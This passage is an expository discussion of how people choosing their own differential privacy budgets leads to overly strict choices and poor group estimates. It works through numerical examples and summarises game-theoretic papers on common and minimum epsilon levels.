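The first two terms are the variance of the estimate due to sampling and to everyone's noise. The last term is the member's privacy cost, where cᵢ measures how much they care about privacy. The exponent α describes how that cost changes with group size. It is 0 if only the member's own noise matters, negative if secure aggregation hides individuals in a larger total, and positive if every additional member is another possible attacker.

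When a member raises their epsilon, the estimate improves for all k people, but the member counts only their own benefit. The epsilon that minimises their own cost is (4/(cᵢ·k^(2+α)))^(1/3). The epsilon that minimises the group's total cost is (4/(cᵢ·k^(1+α)))^(1/3), which is larger by a factor of k^(1/3). In a group of 1,000, each person therefore chooses an epsilon one tenth of the group's optimum, and the noise in the estimate has 100 times the variance it would have at that optimum.

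Suppose those 1,000 people all have a c of 1, α is 0 and the data have a variance of 0.25. If each person sets their own epsilon, they choose about 0.016, and the estimate has a variance of about 7.9. That is far worse than the 0.25 they would get from their own data alone, so nobody would join. At the group's best epsilon, about 0.16, the variance is 0.08. Each member's total loss, including privacy, is then 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 they would have alone, so everyone has a reason to take part.

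Bassily and colleagues prove that letting people choose their own epsilon makes large groups substantially more accurate only if α is below −½, meaning that privacy costs fall quickly as the group grows. A planner who controls everything can do this for any α below ½. Most of the loss disappears if someone sets one epsilon for the whole group and people decide only whether to join. The total cost then stays within a constant factor of the planner's best, and for large groups with α below ½, that factor is less than (c_max/c_min)^(2/3). If the most concerned person cares eight times as much about privacy as the least concerned, the total cost could still be up to four times the planner's best.

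The common epsilon must also suit the people the group wants to keep. In one example, four people have a c of 0.1 and a fifth has a c of 0.4. The total cost is lowest at an epsilon of 1.71, but the fifth person is then better off leaving. Lowering epsilon to 1.5 would keep that person in the group and raise the total cost only from about 3.05 to 3.09.

This is an argument against letting people set their own budgets, but not against giving them different budgets. The all-powerful planner still gives people who care more about privacy a smaller epsilon, though the differences are modest. Someone who cares eight times as much gets half the epsilon.

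The model differs from AI training in important ways. It covers averages rather than gradients, members add their own noise, and everyone knows how much the others care about privacy. People could have an even stronger incentive to choose a strict budget with a public AI model, because they can use it whether or not they contributed.

Setting a minimum epsilon is a less restrictive remedy than requiring everyone to use the same one. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) analyzes a similar game, in which everyone benefits from the result and people choose how precisely to report their data. It proves that a suitable minimum precision makes the estimate more accurate without driving people away. In the paper's simulations, the improvement was at most 20% to 40%. A real service would have to set the minimum without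 knowing people's preferences, and a minimum set too high would exclude the people who most want protection.

These incentives arise when people are willing to trade privacy for accuracy. Someone with a fixed privacy requirement has no reason to misstate it. *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) analyses fixed requirements with a trusted analyst who weights people's data accordingly, and finds that honest reporting is in everyone's interest even without payments.

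Under Sample, if most people choose overly strict budgets, attacks on the lenient minority become more successful. This could create a feedback loop by giving the minority a reason to choose stricter budgets too, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

When people's data are related, those who ignore the harm to others' privacy will tend to choose budgets that are too loose, just as those who ignore the benefit to others choose budgets that are too strict. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) models people whose data are correlated, so that one person's participation reduces privacy even for those who stay out. *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (2025) models a similar loss in federated learning, where participants choose their own budgets and information about them can spread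 through their social contacts.
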